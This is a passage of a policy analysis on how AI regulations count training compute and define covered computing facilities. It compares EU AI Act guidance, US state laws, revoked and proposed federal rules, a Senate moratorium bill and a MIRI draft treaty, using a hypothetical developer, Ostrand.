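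If the outside company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. If Ostrand keeps its training compute secret, its customers could therefore face a limit 30 times lower than they otherwise would.

A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model crosses the limit takes on the duties for systemic-risk models, including notification, but its documentation duties cover only the modification. Few companies are likely to be in this position, because the European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the test, and its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. Customers who fine-tune a model through Ostrand's online service may not count as outside modifiers, because control over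 the weights is an important factor under the guidelines and Ostrand normally keeps that control.

The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using a further 2 × 10^24. The final model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is over the threshold. But the first company's own model is still under it, and the second company doesn't become a provider because it used 22% of the original amount, less than one-third. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat the second company as the provider if the modification had significantly changed the model.

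### Synthetic data, failures and experiments

The hardest cases involve work that contributes to a model indirectly or not at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise several of these cases in arguing for rules based on the company rather than the model. They accept that each question can be answered, but object that each has many possible answers, that legislators must choose clearly among them, and that different states may choose differently. A model could then be covered in one state but not in another with a very similar law.

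The first example in the European Commission's guidelines is synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model has produced. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes compute used for data that is later discarded. If a model produces 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. The exception for public data is practical, since it may be impossible to tell synthetic data apart from other public text. A developer could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, but few would give competitors such expensive material for that reason. The guidelines also don't limit the rule to data that the developer generated itself, so a company that buys a private synthetic dataset may have to count compute that it has no records of.

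The American clauses don't mention synthetic data. They count the computing used for reinforcement learning, which includes generating the model's answers during that process. It is much less clear whether they count the computing used months earlier to generate pre-training text with an older model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that training runs routinely break down partway through, after which the developer restarts from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). They ask whether the repeated work should count twice. They also ask whether to count the compute used for an experimental technique that doesn't noticeably improve the model's capability.

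The Commission doesn't address either case by name. Under its general rule, work lost in a crash probably doesn't count, because none of it survives in the finished model. Compute spent on the failed technique probably does count if the developer keeps the resulting weights, because it directly contributed to changing them. The hardware method makes it easy to count the lost work by mistake, because multiplying the number of chips by the whole time they were in use includes those hours unless the developer subtracts them. The American clauses don't settle the question either. "Original training run" could mean the successful run or the whole attempt, including its interruptions.

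The rules on small exploratory experiments, which Ball and Ramakrishnan don't list, are clearer in Europe. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for research that leads to a more efficient training technique, or for failed synthetic data experiments whose results the developer discards. This removes most of the work on Ostrand's research cluster from the total. In the United States, the phrase "original training run" suggests that these experiments don't count either, but doesn't guarantee it.

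The words "by humans" may make the exclusion too narrow. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that developers are trying to automate much of AI research. If an AI system ran a thousand small experiments, read the results and chose the settings for the next large run, humans would not have learnt the lessons, so the exclusion, read literally, would no longer apply.

### Distilled and merged models

The European Commission doesn't require the developer of a distilled model (the "student") to count the compute that trained the larger model (the "teacher"). But the forward passes that produce the teacher outputs the student trains on appear to count under the rules on synthetic data.

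Counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data can put a model over the threshold. Suppose a teacher model with one trillion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and a student model with 100 billion parameters is trained on them. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating the text takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training the student, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's training alone is below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the total of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP is well above it, even without the teacher's own training.

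It is less certain whether a distilled model inherits its teacher's legal status. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law-firm commentary, concludes that smaller variants remain general-purpose models if the larger model met the test. That fits badly with the exclusion of the teacher's training compute, but the Commission's broad view of what counts as the same model gives it some support. If Ostrand distilled its own model, the Commission might treat the student as a further stage in the teacher's development, but that argument would not apply if an unrelated company did the distilling.

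The American clauses refer to modifications of a "preceding foundation model". A student model has its own weights, so it is difficult to describe as a modification of the teacher. Small models can still be very capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months and was probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

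Merging combines the weights of two or more trained models, for instance by averaging them. Merging itself takes very little compute, but the Commission also counts the compute used to train the models being merged. Two separate models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore give a merged model a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers often merge several versions of one original model. It would make sense to count the shared pre-training only once in that case, but the guidelines don't specify this. The American clauses don't deal with merging, and they refer to a single preceding model, which fits poorly because a merged model has at least two.

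### Learning after release and inherited discoveries

Developers today mostly train a model and then release it with fixed weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what would happen if models learned continuously while customers used them. Counting all the compute used to run such models would put many of them over the threshold, including weak but popular ones. A legislator could instead try to separate intensive training from occasional updates, but would have to define the boundary between them.

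The European Commission counts updates to the weights made after release, since its general rule covers them and it expects providers to keep monitoring compute. The recital behind the rule refers only to work "prior to deployment", so a provider might dispute this. Compute used to answer a customer would not count if the weights don't change. If the model also learned from the conversation, producing the answer could be the first step of a training update too, and the guidelines don't explain how to divide the compute between the two. The American clauses count "subsequent" fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without setting an end date, so they also cover training after release.

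In Ball and Ramakrishnan's most difficult case, a covered model helps its developer discover a better architecture (the basic design of a neural network), and the developer uses that architecture to train a new model with less compute than the threshold. Should the new model be covered because a covered model contributed to its design? Would the answer change if people did half the work, or if the new model went on to discover another architecture?

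No current text extends coverage from an earlier model to a later one in this way. The Commission's general rule might count the compute spent on the search, particularly if the search was automated, but nothing in it adds the compute used to train the model that did the searching. Under California's law, Ostrand would remain a frontier developer because it had trained the earlier model. But the new model would not be a frontier model, so Ostrand could release it without the transparency report required for frontier models.

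### A count for one model

Ostrand builds a second, smaller model. At the campus, Ostrand uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the first run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. It uses another 2 × 10^25 in its two rented cloud regions to generate private synthetic data. On the research cluster, it uses 1 × 10^25 on failed runs, whose results it discards.

| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^26? | Where the counted work took place |
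|---|---|---|---|
| First run only | 7 × 10^25 | No | Campus |
| First run and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | No | Campus |
| The same, plus failed runs | 1.0 × 10^26 | No, exactly equal | Campus, research cluster |
| The same, plus synthetic data but not failed runs | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Campus, cloud regions |
| Everything | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Campus, research cluster, cloud regions |

A narrow reading of the American clauses gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model is not a frontier model. The European counting method gives 1.1 × 10^26, which would exceed the American threshold. Adding only the failed runs would not change the result, since the laws require more than 10^26. Ostrand is a frontier developer in either case because of its first model. For a company with no earlier frontier model, whether the American rules applied could depend on how synthetic data is counted.

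The first run alone is seven times the EU threshold, so the counting method affects only the figure Ostrand reports. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's cost test, the first run costs about $98 million at $2 per H100-hour, just below the $100 million limit. Adding any of the other items takes the model over that limit.

Estimation error also matters. With a 30% margin of error, an honest estimate of 9 × 10^25 FLOP could mean a true figure from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. The American clauses specify no margin of error or estimation method.

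None of these counting rules requires a particular site to keep records. In Europe, according to the European Commission, Ostrand, as the provider, must describe the computational resources it used, and the Commission's AI Office can request that technical documentation. Ostrand still has to get the information from the sites where the work took place. The campus can supply logs of its training runs. Getting the information from the cloud regions is harder because the same machines also serve customers, so Ostrand needs records that separate responses to customers from synthetic data.

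The research cluster contributes nothing to the European total, but Ostrand would need the cluster's records to show that the failed runs were discarded. Excluding computation therefore requires almost as much evidence as including it. Under the narrow American reading, the campus logs are enough to calculate the total, but Ostrand would want the other records if an official or a court disputed its reading.

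### How many models will pass?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many publicly released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. Their 90% intervals are wide:

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

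They started by projecting all the compute the world will use for AI. Past data on training gave a growth rate of 6.3 times a year, and another analyst's model gave 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they describe as subjective, and arrived at about 4.1 times a year. They then assigned 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023, and counted the models above each threshold.

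The forecast leaves out models that developers use only internally. Its totals can also differ from the number of models that a given law will cover, because some models never reach the European or American market and companies that modify existing models may create additional ones. Epoch's database includes only notable models, which probably makes the medians too low.

The evidence since then is consistent with rapid growth but isn't enough to check the numbers closely. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The later projection for 10^26 FLOP cited by the Center for Data Innovation is broadly compatible with Kumar and Manning's median, but it also comes from Epoch, so it is weak independent support. Checking the numbers properly would require a new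 count of released models by the same criteria.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. If leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, as EconoTimes reports, the threshold would now be 10^26 FLOP. However, a developer might not know whether its model was covered until it learned how much compute its competitors had used.

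The European threshold has not changed so far, according to the available reports. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to review it, based on an internal note that the news service MLex had seen. In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

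### Why the thresholds leave out inference

No current threshold counts the compute that a developer uses to serve customers. The European method does count the inference used to generate private synthetic data, but only when that data goes into training.

The main reason to leave out the rest is that total inference mostly measures popularity. Suppose Ostrand's model has one trillion active parameters and gives 500 million answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long. That takes about 10^24 FLOP a day, so the model would reach 10^26 FLOP after 100 days. A harmless model with the same size and traffic would reach it just as quickly, while a much more dangerous model with few users might never reach it. The developer also can't know the total before release.

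The amount of inference compute used per task is a better guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did better on many tasks when it ran for longer before answering. But a threshold based on compute per task would need a different design, because the same model may use very little compute on one question and much more on the next, and the customer may decide how much.

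*Beyond Training* criticizes the omission. It cites earlier research on four ways to obtain frontier capabilities with less training compute than the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra inference. A careful counting rule can account for much of the first three, for example by adding the compute behind any weights that a developer reuses. Extra inference adds nothing to training compute, so even a perfect count of training compute would not include it.

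### Can a first filter tolerate these errors?

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler argued. *Beyond Training* similarly describes thresholds as a useful preliminary screen that needs other rules alongside it. A filter's mistakes are acceptable if a later stage corrects them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law constantly uses proxies, but they argue that training compute is becoming a worse one and that developers will have an incentive to keep models just below the threshold. Regulators would then have to investigate training practices closely, which would burden both regulators and developers without necessarily making anyone safer.

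The reply works better for the EU than for the United States, because the EU lets a provider contest the presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission places the burden of proof on the provider, keeps the duties in force while it considers the argument, and doesn't accept safety measures as a reason for exemption. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The EU can therefore correct both kinds of counting error, though slowly.

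SB 53 has no such second stage for individual models. If the total for Ostrand's second model is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, its release requires no transparency report under California law. If the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the release requires a report and summaries of Ostrand's assessments of catastrophic risk. The difference between the two totals is the compute for synthetic data, which the California text doesn't mention. The Department of Technology could recommend a clearer definition in its annual review, and the Commission's annex would be a reasonable model for one.

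## How do rules define a covered computing facility, and when do several sites count as one?

A facility rule applies to machines and buildings regardless of how they are used. Training compute isn't very useful for defining a covered facility, because a new data centre hasn't trained anything yet. Drafters instead use computing speed, electricity use, the number of chips, or how quickly the chips exchange data. They also have to decide where one facility ends and the next begins.

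Four texts from 2023 to 2026 define a covered facility in detail. The earliest, Executive Order 14110, has been revoked. Another is a regulation that the Commerce Department proposed to carry out that order. The other two are a Senate bill to halt the construction of AI data centres and a draft treaty that no government has adopted. None of them binds Ostrand today, but anyone drafting a new facility rule would probably start from one of them.

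### The cluster test in Executive Order 14110

The order, as the Federal Register (2023) printed it, told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. A report had to state where the cluster was and how much computing power it had. The Secretary was supposed to define which clusters counted. Until then, a default test applied to any cluster that met three conditions:

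- Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- Data-centre networking of over 100 Gbit/s (100 billion bits per second) connected them "transitively", so two machines counted as connected if a chain of links through other machines joined them.
- It had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

"Theoretical maximum" refers to peak speed, so utilisation made no difference.

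It is hard to tell whether Ostrand's campus would have met the speed condition, because the order didn't name a number format, and chips run faster in less precise ones. In a 16-bit format, 100,000 H100s have a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 1% below the limit. In an 8-bit format, they are about twice as fast, at 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The sparsity feature that NVIDIA includes in its headline figures would double either number.

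The words "for training AI" narrow this a little by excluding formats that nobody can train in, but they probably don't exclude 8-bit formats. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes 8-bit training at 50% utilisation when estimating how long a run takes, and calls those assumptions realistic but optimistic. "Theoretical maximum" also suggests the fastest format that works. On that reading, the campus was covered by a wide margin.

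The order didn't define "a single datacenter" either. Suppose the campus consists of two halls with 50,000 chips each, so that each hall has a peak 8-bit speed of 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Neither hall reaches the limit if they count as separate data centres, but the campus is at almost twice the limit if it counts as one.

The speed threshold did fit well with the order's threshold for reporting models. A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s is about as fast as Ostrand's campus in a 16-bit format, so it could train a reportable model in roughly a month. A cluster half as fast would need about two months and would not have had to be reported itself, although the developer would still have had to report the model.

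A note in the U.S. Code records that Executive Order 14148 revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The Commerce Department's version

Before the revocation, in January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the most capable models. That September, it proposed a permanent reporting rule with a revised definition of a cluster (Federal Register, 2024).

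The new definition no longer required the machines to be in a single data centre. This widened the rule, since two halls or even two sites could now form one cluster. The definition also raised the network condition from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which narrowed the rule. The notice gave no reason for either change. The definition also specified that the speed had to be greater than 10^20 operations per second "without sparsity".

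AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which they do in one step. In a footnote, the bureau counted that step as two operations, in line with industry practice. Otherwise, a company could have halved its reported speed by counting the step as one operation, which would have put Ostrand's campus back at 9.9 × 10^19 even in an 8-bit format. The proposal settled two of the ambiguities that could double or halve the result, but left the number format open.

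The duty fell on "covered U.S. persons", including citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under US law, together with its foreign branches. An American company's cluster in Norway would have counted if the company owned it directly, but might not have if a subsidiary formed under Norwegian law owned it.

Covered persons would have notified the bureau every quarter of anything they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. The listed topics all concerned models: how the company protected its training runs, who held the weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. The list didn't include a cluster's location or computing power, although the executive order required companies to report both. The list was open-ended, so the bureau could have asked about them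 anyway. But if a company owned a large cluster and trained no models, most of the questions would not have applied to it.

It was also unclear whether companies had to report clusters they already had. The order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, but the proposed text covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. These are all events, so a company that had finished building might have had nothing new to report. The bureau's explanation suggests that it expected such companies to report.

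The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that new respondents would together spend about 5,000 hours a year on reports. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an archive entry based on a copy from November 2024, lists the rule as not finalised. The order behind the rule was revoked in January 2025.

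### A building ban based on land, ownership and power

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, on 25 March, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on several subjects, including federal approval of AI products before release.

The bill defines an AI data centre as a collection of buildings, equipment and other stationary items, such as server racks, on one site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". The same entity, or companies under common control with it, must own or operate the collection. The collection must also meet one of two tests. The first is that it is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale". The second is that it has a power capacity or peak load above 20 MW and either can deliver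 at least 20 kW to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling on the hardware.

Ostrand's campus passes both tests. Its power is well over 20 MW however it is counted, and a rack designed to hold two of its eight-chip servers needs slightly more than 20 kW.

The second test doesn't mention AI, so a 25 MW liquid-cooled supercomputer used only for weather forecasting would count as an "artificial intelligence data center". The rack and cooling conditions are presumably meant to exclude ordinary data centres, and they may do so, but they can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing.

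The research cluster draws 11 MW, so by itself it fails the power test, but it is probably covered under the first test. The bill doesn't define "at scale". Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which makes the cluster's 8,000 chips worth roughly $250 million. Ostrand could argue that 20 MW indicates the size Congress had in mind and that its cluster is only for experiments. But if "at scale" also meant more than 20 MW, the first test would add very little to the power test.

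Ostrand's headquarters is arguably a building that the company uses for "the development" of AI models at scale, because staff design models there. On that reading, the bill would stop Ostrand from extending its offices. A court would probably reject that reading because the defined term is "data centre", and an office without a large cluster isn't a data centre in ordinary English.

Existing facilities could keep running, so Ostrand could continue training larger models at the campus, although the bill's findings quote warnings that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Replacing the H100s with newer chips would probably be an "upgrade", though the bill doesn't define that word. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre and could inspect sites to check the information. The reports would cover matters such as water use, emissions, noise and wages, but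 none of the listed items concerns the models that a site trains or runs.

The bill's export controls go beyond this definition. They would stop computing hardware from going to countries without comparable laws if the hardware was for an AI data centre or "otherwise" for training or deploying AI models at scale, whatever type of facility housed it.

An executive order of July 2025 also defines data centres by power, but it aims to get them built faster. It defines a "Data Center Project" as one that needs more than 100 MW of new load dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation (Federal Register, 2025). A new campus like Ostrand's would qualify if the calculation included all the servers' power, with or without cooling, but not if it included only the chips' power.

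### A draft treaty that applies to 17 chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current techniques. Their November 2025 draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent this, though they accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

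Given that aim, the draft sets a very low limit. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips whose combined speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which is 15,824 trillion FLOP/s or 1,280 GB. The draft specifies a 16-bit format, so it avoids the ambiguity in the executive order.

Chips belong to the same cluster if they are physically co-located, if the links between their servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. Two eight-chip H100 servers have exactly 16 chips and fall just outside the definition. Adding a third server in the same building brings all three within it, even if no cable connects them.

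The number 16 comes from the draft's limits on training. Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as well as further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before the agreement. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. By the authors' calculation, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. An unregistered cluster of that size could therefore reach the monitored range, but reaching the banned range would be impractical. Ostrand's research cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in under four days, and the campus would in about seven hours.

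Unlike the other three definitions, which apply to sites as they exist, the draft would also change where chips are, creating the sites that inspectors then monitor. Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters and bring them into facilities it had declared to the coalition, with a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

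Besides limiting hardware, the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, research on training outside monitored facilities, and work on better AI chips. It exempts research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if that research doesn't advance general abilities. The research limits apply wherever people work, so although Ostrand's headquarters has no covered cluster, much of what its researchers do there would need monitoring or would have to stop.

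The authors think a limit on clusters can't work alone, because better algorithms weaken it just as they weaken a compute threshold. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after another. Officials would soon have to monitor home computers, which the authors doubt is practical and consider undesirable. The argument depends on the estimate, but better algorithms would weaken any facility rule with a fixed number to some degree.

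### What each measure leaves out

The definitions use different units, so converting them to one makes them easier to compare. Ostrand's campus uses about 1.4 kW per H100, including servers and cooling. We can use that rate to make a rough estimate of the smallest facility each rule would cover.

| Rule | Limit | Size in H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce proposal, at 16-bit speed | 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | 141 MW |
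| The same, at 8-bit speed | 10^20 FLOP/s | 50,500 | 71 MW |
| July 2025 order | Over 100 MW of new load | 71,000 | 100 MW |
| S. 4214, power test | Over 20 MW | 14,300 | 20 MW |
| MIRI draft | Over 16 H100-equivalents | 17 | 24 kW |

At 16-bit speed, the MIRI limit is about 6,000 times lower than the executive order's, a difference that matters far more than the choice of unit. A facility at the limit of S. 4214's power test could perform 10^26 FLOP in about seven months at 40% utilisation, so that bill would cover many facilities where a frontier training run is possible but slow.

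Speed is the most closely related of the four measures to training compute, but it's also the easiest to dispute, as the campus shows, and an official can't read it off a meter. Electricity is much simpler to check because utilities already measure it. However, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. A limit in megawatts also loosens over time, because a company can fit more computing into the same 20 MW as chips become more efficient.

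An inspector can count chips by walking along the racks, but the count is only useful if everybody uses the same chip. The MIRI draft therefore counts other chips as H100 equivalents according to their speed, so its chip count is effectively a measure of speed. Its separate memory limit would cover some clusters of slow chips with a lot of memory.

Network speed indicates whether machines can work together or merely share a building. Scher and colleagues observe that training, with the methods of 2025, needs much faster connections than inference does. A high network-speed threshold therefore tends to exclude sites that only serve customers. That suits a rule about training, but it would be a defect in a rule about the security of weights, because a site that serves customers holds a copy of the model. The executive order and the Commerce proposal did not specify whether their network figures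 applied to each link, each machine or the whole cluster. In the MIRI draft, the figure is the combined speed of all links between separate servers.

Officials would also need to find the places a rule covers, and small ones are hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, or some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Ostrand's research cluster is barely above that level, at 11 MW, and shares its building with other tenants. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to locate, which is a serious problem for a rule that starts at 17 chips.

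The owners of AI chips appear to be easier to identify than the chips' locations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified facilities holding only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large facilities, which makes the comparison a little unfair. Even so, a regulator would start with more information if it identified the companies first and asked them to list their sites than if it searched for the sites directly.

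### When separate places are one facility

If Ostrand had built two campuses 50 km apart, each with 40,000 H100s, joined them with a fast private line and trained one model on both, each campus would have an 8-bit speed of about 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Together they would have about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, well over the executive order's limit.

Under the order's default test, the machines form two clusters because they aren't in a single data centre, and neither cluster is large enough to report. The Commerce proposal would probably have treated them as one cluster if the line between them was faster than 300 Gbit/s. Ostrand could have replied that a 50 km line isn't "data center networking", a phrase the proposal kept from the order without defining it. But the bureau had removed the words about a single data centre, deliberately or not, and it would be odd to read the same requirement back into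 the words that remained.

Under S. 4214, several sites count as one if they are connected and under common control, regardless of network speed or whether they share work. Sites 50 km apart aren't "contiguous" or "adjacent", terms familiar from US air-pollution law, but they might be "otherwise connected" if a fibre-optic cable counts as a connection. Courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by looking at the items before it, which here are both about land. By that reasoning, a shared road or power line between neighbouring plots could be enough, but a long data cable probably wouldn't be.

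Whether the campuses count as one facility hardly matters for S. 4214 in this example, because each draws about 56 MW and is covered separately. It would matter for smaller sites. If Ostrand owned two neighbouring 11 MW buildings, they would pass the power test only if counted together, at 22 MW. If a competitor owned one of them, the ownership condition would prevent them from being added together, however close they were. The bill's definition of common control covers direct ownership, so it avoids the slip in the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate.

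The MIRI draft would treat the two campuses as a single cluster because they perform a workload together, regardless of the distance between them or who owns them. Each campus is so far above the limit that combining them changes nothing. A low limit makes the rules for combining sites less important, but it also covers a very large number of places.

Developers do train single models across several data centres. Google's 2023 technical report on its Gemini models describes training the largest, Gemini Ultra, on Google's own chips in multiple data centres linked by the company's network. Under the executive order's cluster test, each data centre would have counted separately. Under the Commerce proposal they could have counted together, and under the MIRI draft they certainly would. Under S. 4214, common control would be easy to show, so the result would depend on where the sites are and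 what "connected" means.

Ansari lists training spread across many sites as one of the main threats to rules that depend on hardware. To address this, the MIRI draft would require even small clusters to be registered once they pass a limit on either speed or memory.

Under a workload test, whether two data centres count as one facility may change from week to week, and only the operator knows if they are working on the same model. An adjacency test has neither problem, because anyone can check on a map whether two plots touch, and the answer rarely changes. If Ostrand used its two campuses jointly in March and separately in April, they would be one facility in March and two in April under a rule based purely on shared work. The MIRI draft avoids this by also counting sites as one if they are co-located or connected by a fast link. A reporting rule could instead depend on whether the sites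 are able to work together, which is roughly what the Commerce proposal did with its network condition.

### Landlords, cloud providers and tenants

Ostrand owns the chips in its research cluster but not the building. In its two cloud regions, it owns neither the chips nor the buildings. A facility rule has to specify which company owes the duty, and the four texts approach this differently.

The executive order required whoever acquired, developed or possessed a cluster to report it. In a shared building, that is probably the tenant who owns the machines, since the landlord supplies only space, power and cooling. For rented cloud machines, it is probably the cloud provider. A customer that leased an entire cluster for several years and had sole use of it might also count as having acquired or possessed it, in which case both companies would have had to report. Duplicate reports do little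 harm, but if the duty were to guard the building, each company might leave the job to the other.

Under S. 4214, a site can be "a single-occupant or multi-occupant facility", but its equipment must have a common owner or operator. Suppose the shared building has a capacity of 30 MW and can deliver 20 kW to each rack. The landlord owns the building and its electrical equipment, so the building meets the power test as the landlord's data centre. Ostrand's racks inside it may separately count as an AI data centre because of how Ostrand uses them, so the definition could produce two overlapping facilities with different owners.

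This overlap could affect tenants who have nothing to do with AI. If the building is an AI data centre, the ban on upgrading "existing artificial intelligence data centers" applies to it, and a bank renting the next room might be unable to have its power supply improved. Under the ban, construction or upgrading "may not commence or proceed", whoever is doing it. Because the ban doesn't specify who is responsible, there is no need to choose between landlord and tenant, but it is unclear whom the government would pursue after a violation.

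The MIRI draft places its duties on countries, which would then regulate companies under their own laws. It also covers activities split between countries, such as when a company in one country has an employee in a second who remotely operates chips in a third. Under the draft's research limits, each of the three countries would have to prevent the part that takes place in its territory.

For Ostrand, the three main approaches lead to these results. The Commerce proposal would have given much the same answers as the executive order.

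| Part | Executive Order 14110 | S. 4214 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | No cluster | Probably not a data centre | No covered cluster, but research limits apply |
| Campus | Just under the limit at 16-bit speed, over it at 8-bit; Ostrand reports | Covered | Covered |
| Research cluster | Too slow | Probably covered through "at scale"; the building may also be covered through its landlord | Covered |
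| Cloud regions | Depends on the provider's whole cluster; the provider reports | Probably covered through "at scale" | Covered if above 16 H100-equivalents |

A law can also require the owner of the machines to report on its customers. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to propose such a rule for American cloud providers, which it did in January 2024. The order called for providers to tell the department when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity, and to identify that person. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to report their own customers to the provider, which would pass the reports to the department.

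Until the department set its own conditions, a model counted as dangerous enough if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the single-data-centre test. A model above 10^26 operations would not have met this default definition if a foreign customer trained it on a slower cluster, or on several clusters in different data centres. The compute condition alone would have covered those cases. The cluster condition narrowed the rule for no obvious benefit, except that it may have made the provider's job easier by letting it ignore customers on its smaller clusters.

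If Ostrand is an American company, its own use of the cloud regions would not have led to a report. A subsidiary formed abroad might have been a foreign person, but the provider would have had trouble assessing its fine-tuning. Ostrand's main model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, nearly all of it at the campus. The provider would have seen only the small amount of extra work on its own machines and couldn't have told how much training came before. Ansari identifies this as the main limitation of cloud records in general, since each provider's records cover only its own machines and leave out computers that the customer owns.

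## Which activities are covered before a model is released?

Unlike a facility rule, the state laws, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act attach different duties to training, testing, using and selling a model. Their most visible duty, publishing a report on the model, begins only on release, which may be long after the developer has a working model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before its public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, 2025).

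*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. In some ways this is riskier than release, because staff usually have more access than customers do. They often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may let the model read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

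Suppose Ostrand starts work on a successor to its main model, again planned at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Researchers try out ideas on the research cluster and train the model at the campus. The outside firm tests it, and Ostrand's staff begin to use it, including for help designing the next model. Finally, Ostrand sells access to it from the two cloud regions. Ostrand is already a large frontier developer because of its earlier model, so this section looks at the duties the new model adds at each step.

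### Experiments and the training run

None of the small experiments produces a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so the American duties concerning frontier models don't apply to them. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development work on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service.

The large training run triggers more rules, especially in Europe. If Ostrand plans to sell the model there, it must notify the European Commission that its training will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Developers can also sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. They commit to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. Pistillo treats these commitments as duties on models that the Act already covers, so it remains unclear whether they apply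 to a model that will only ever be used inside the company.

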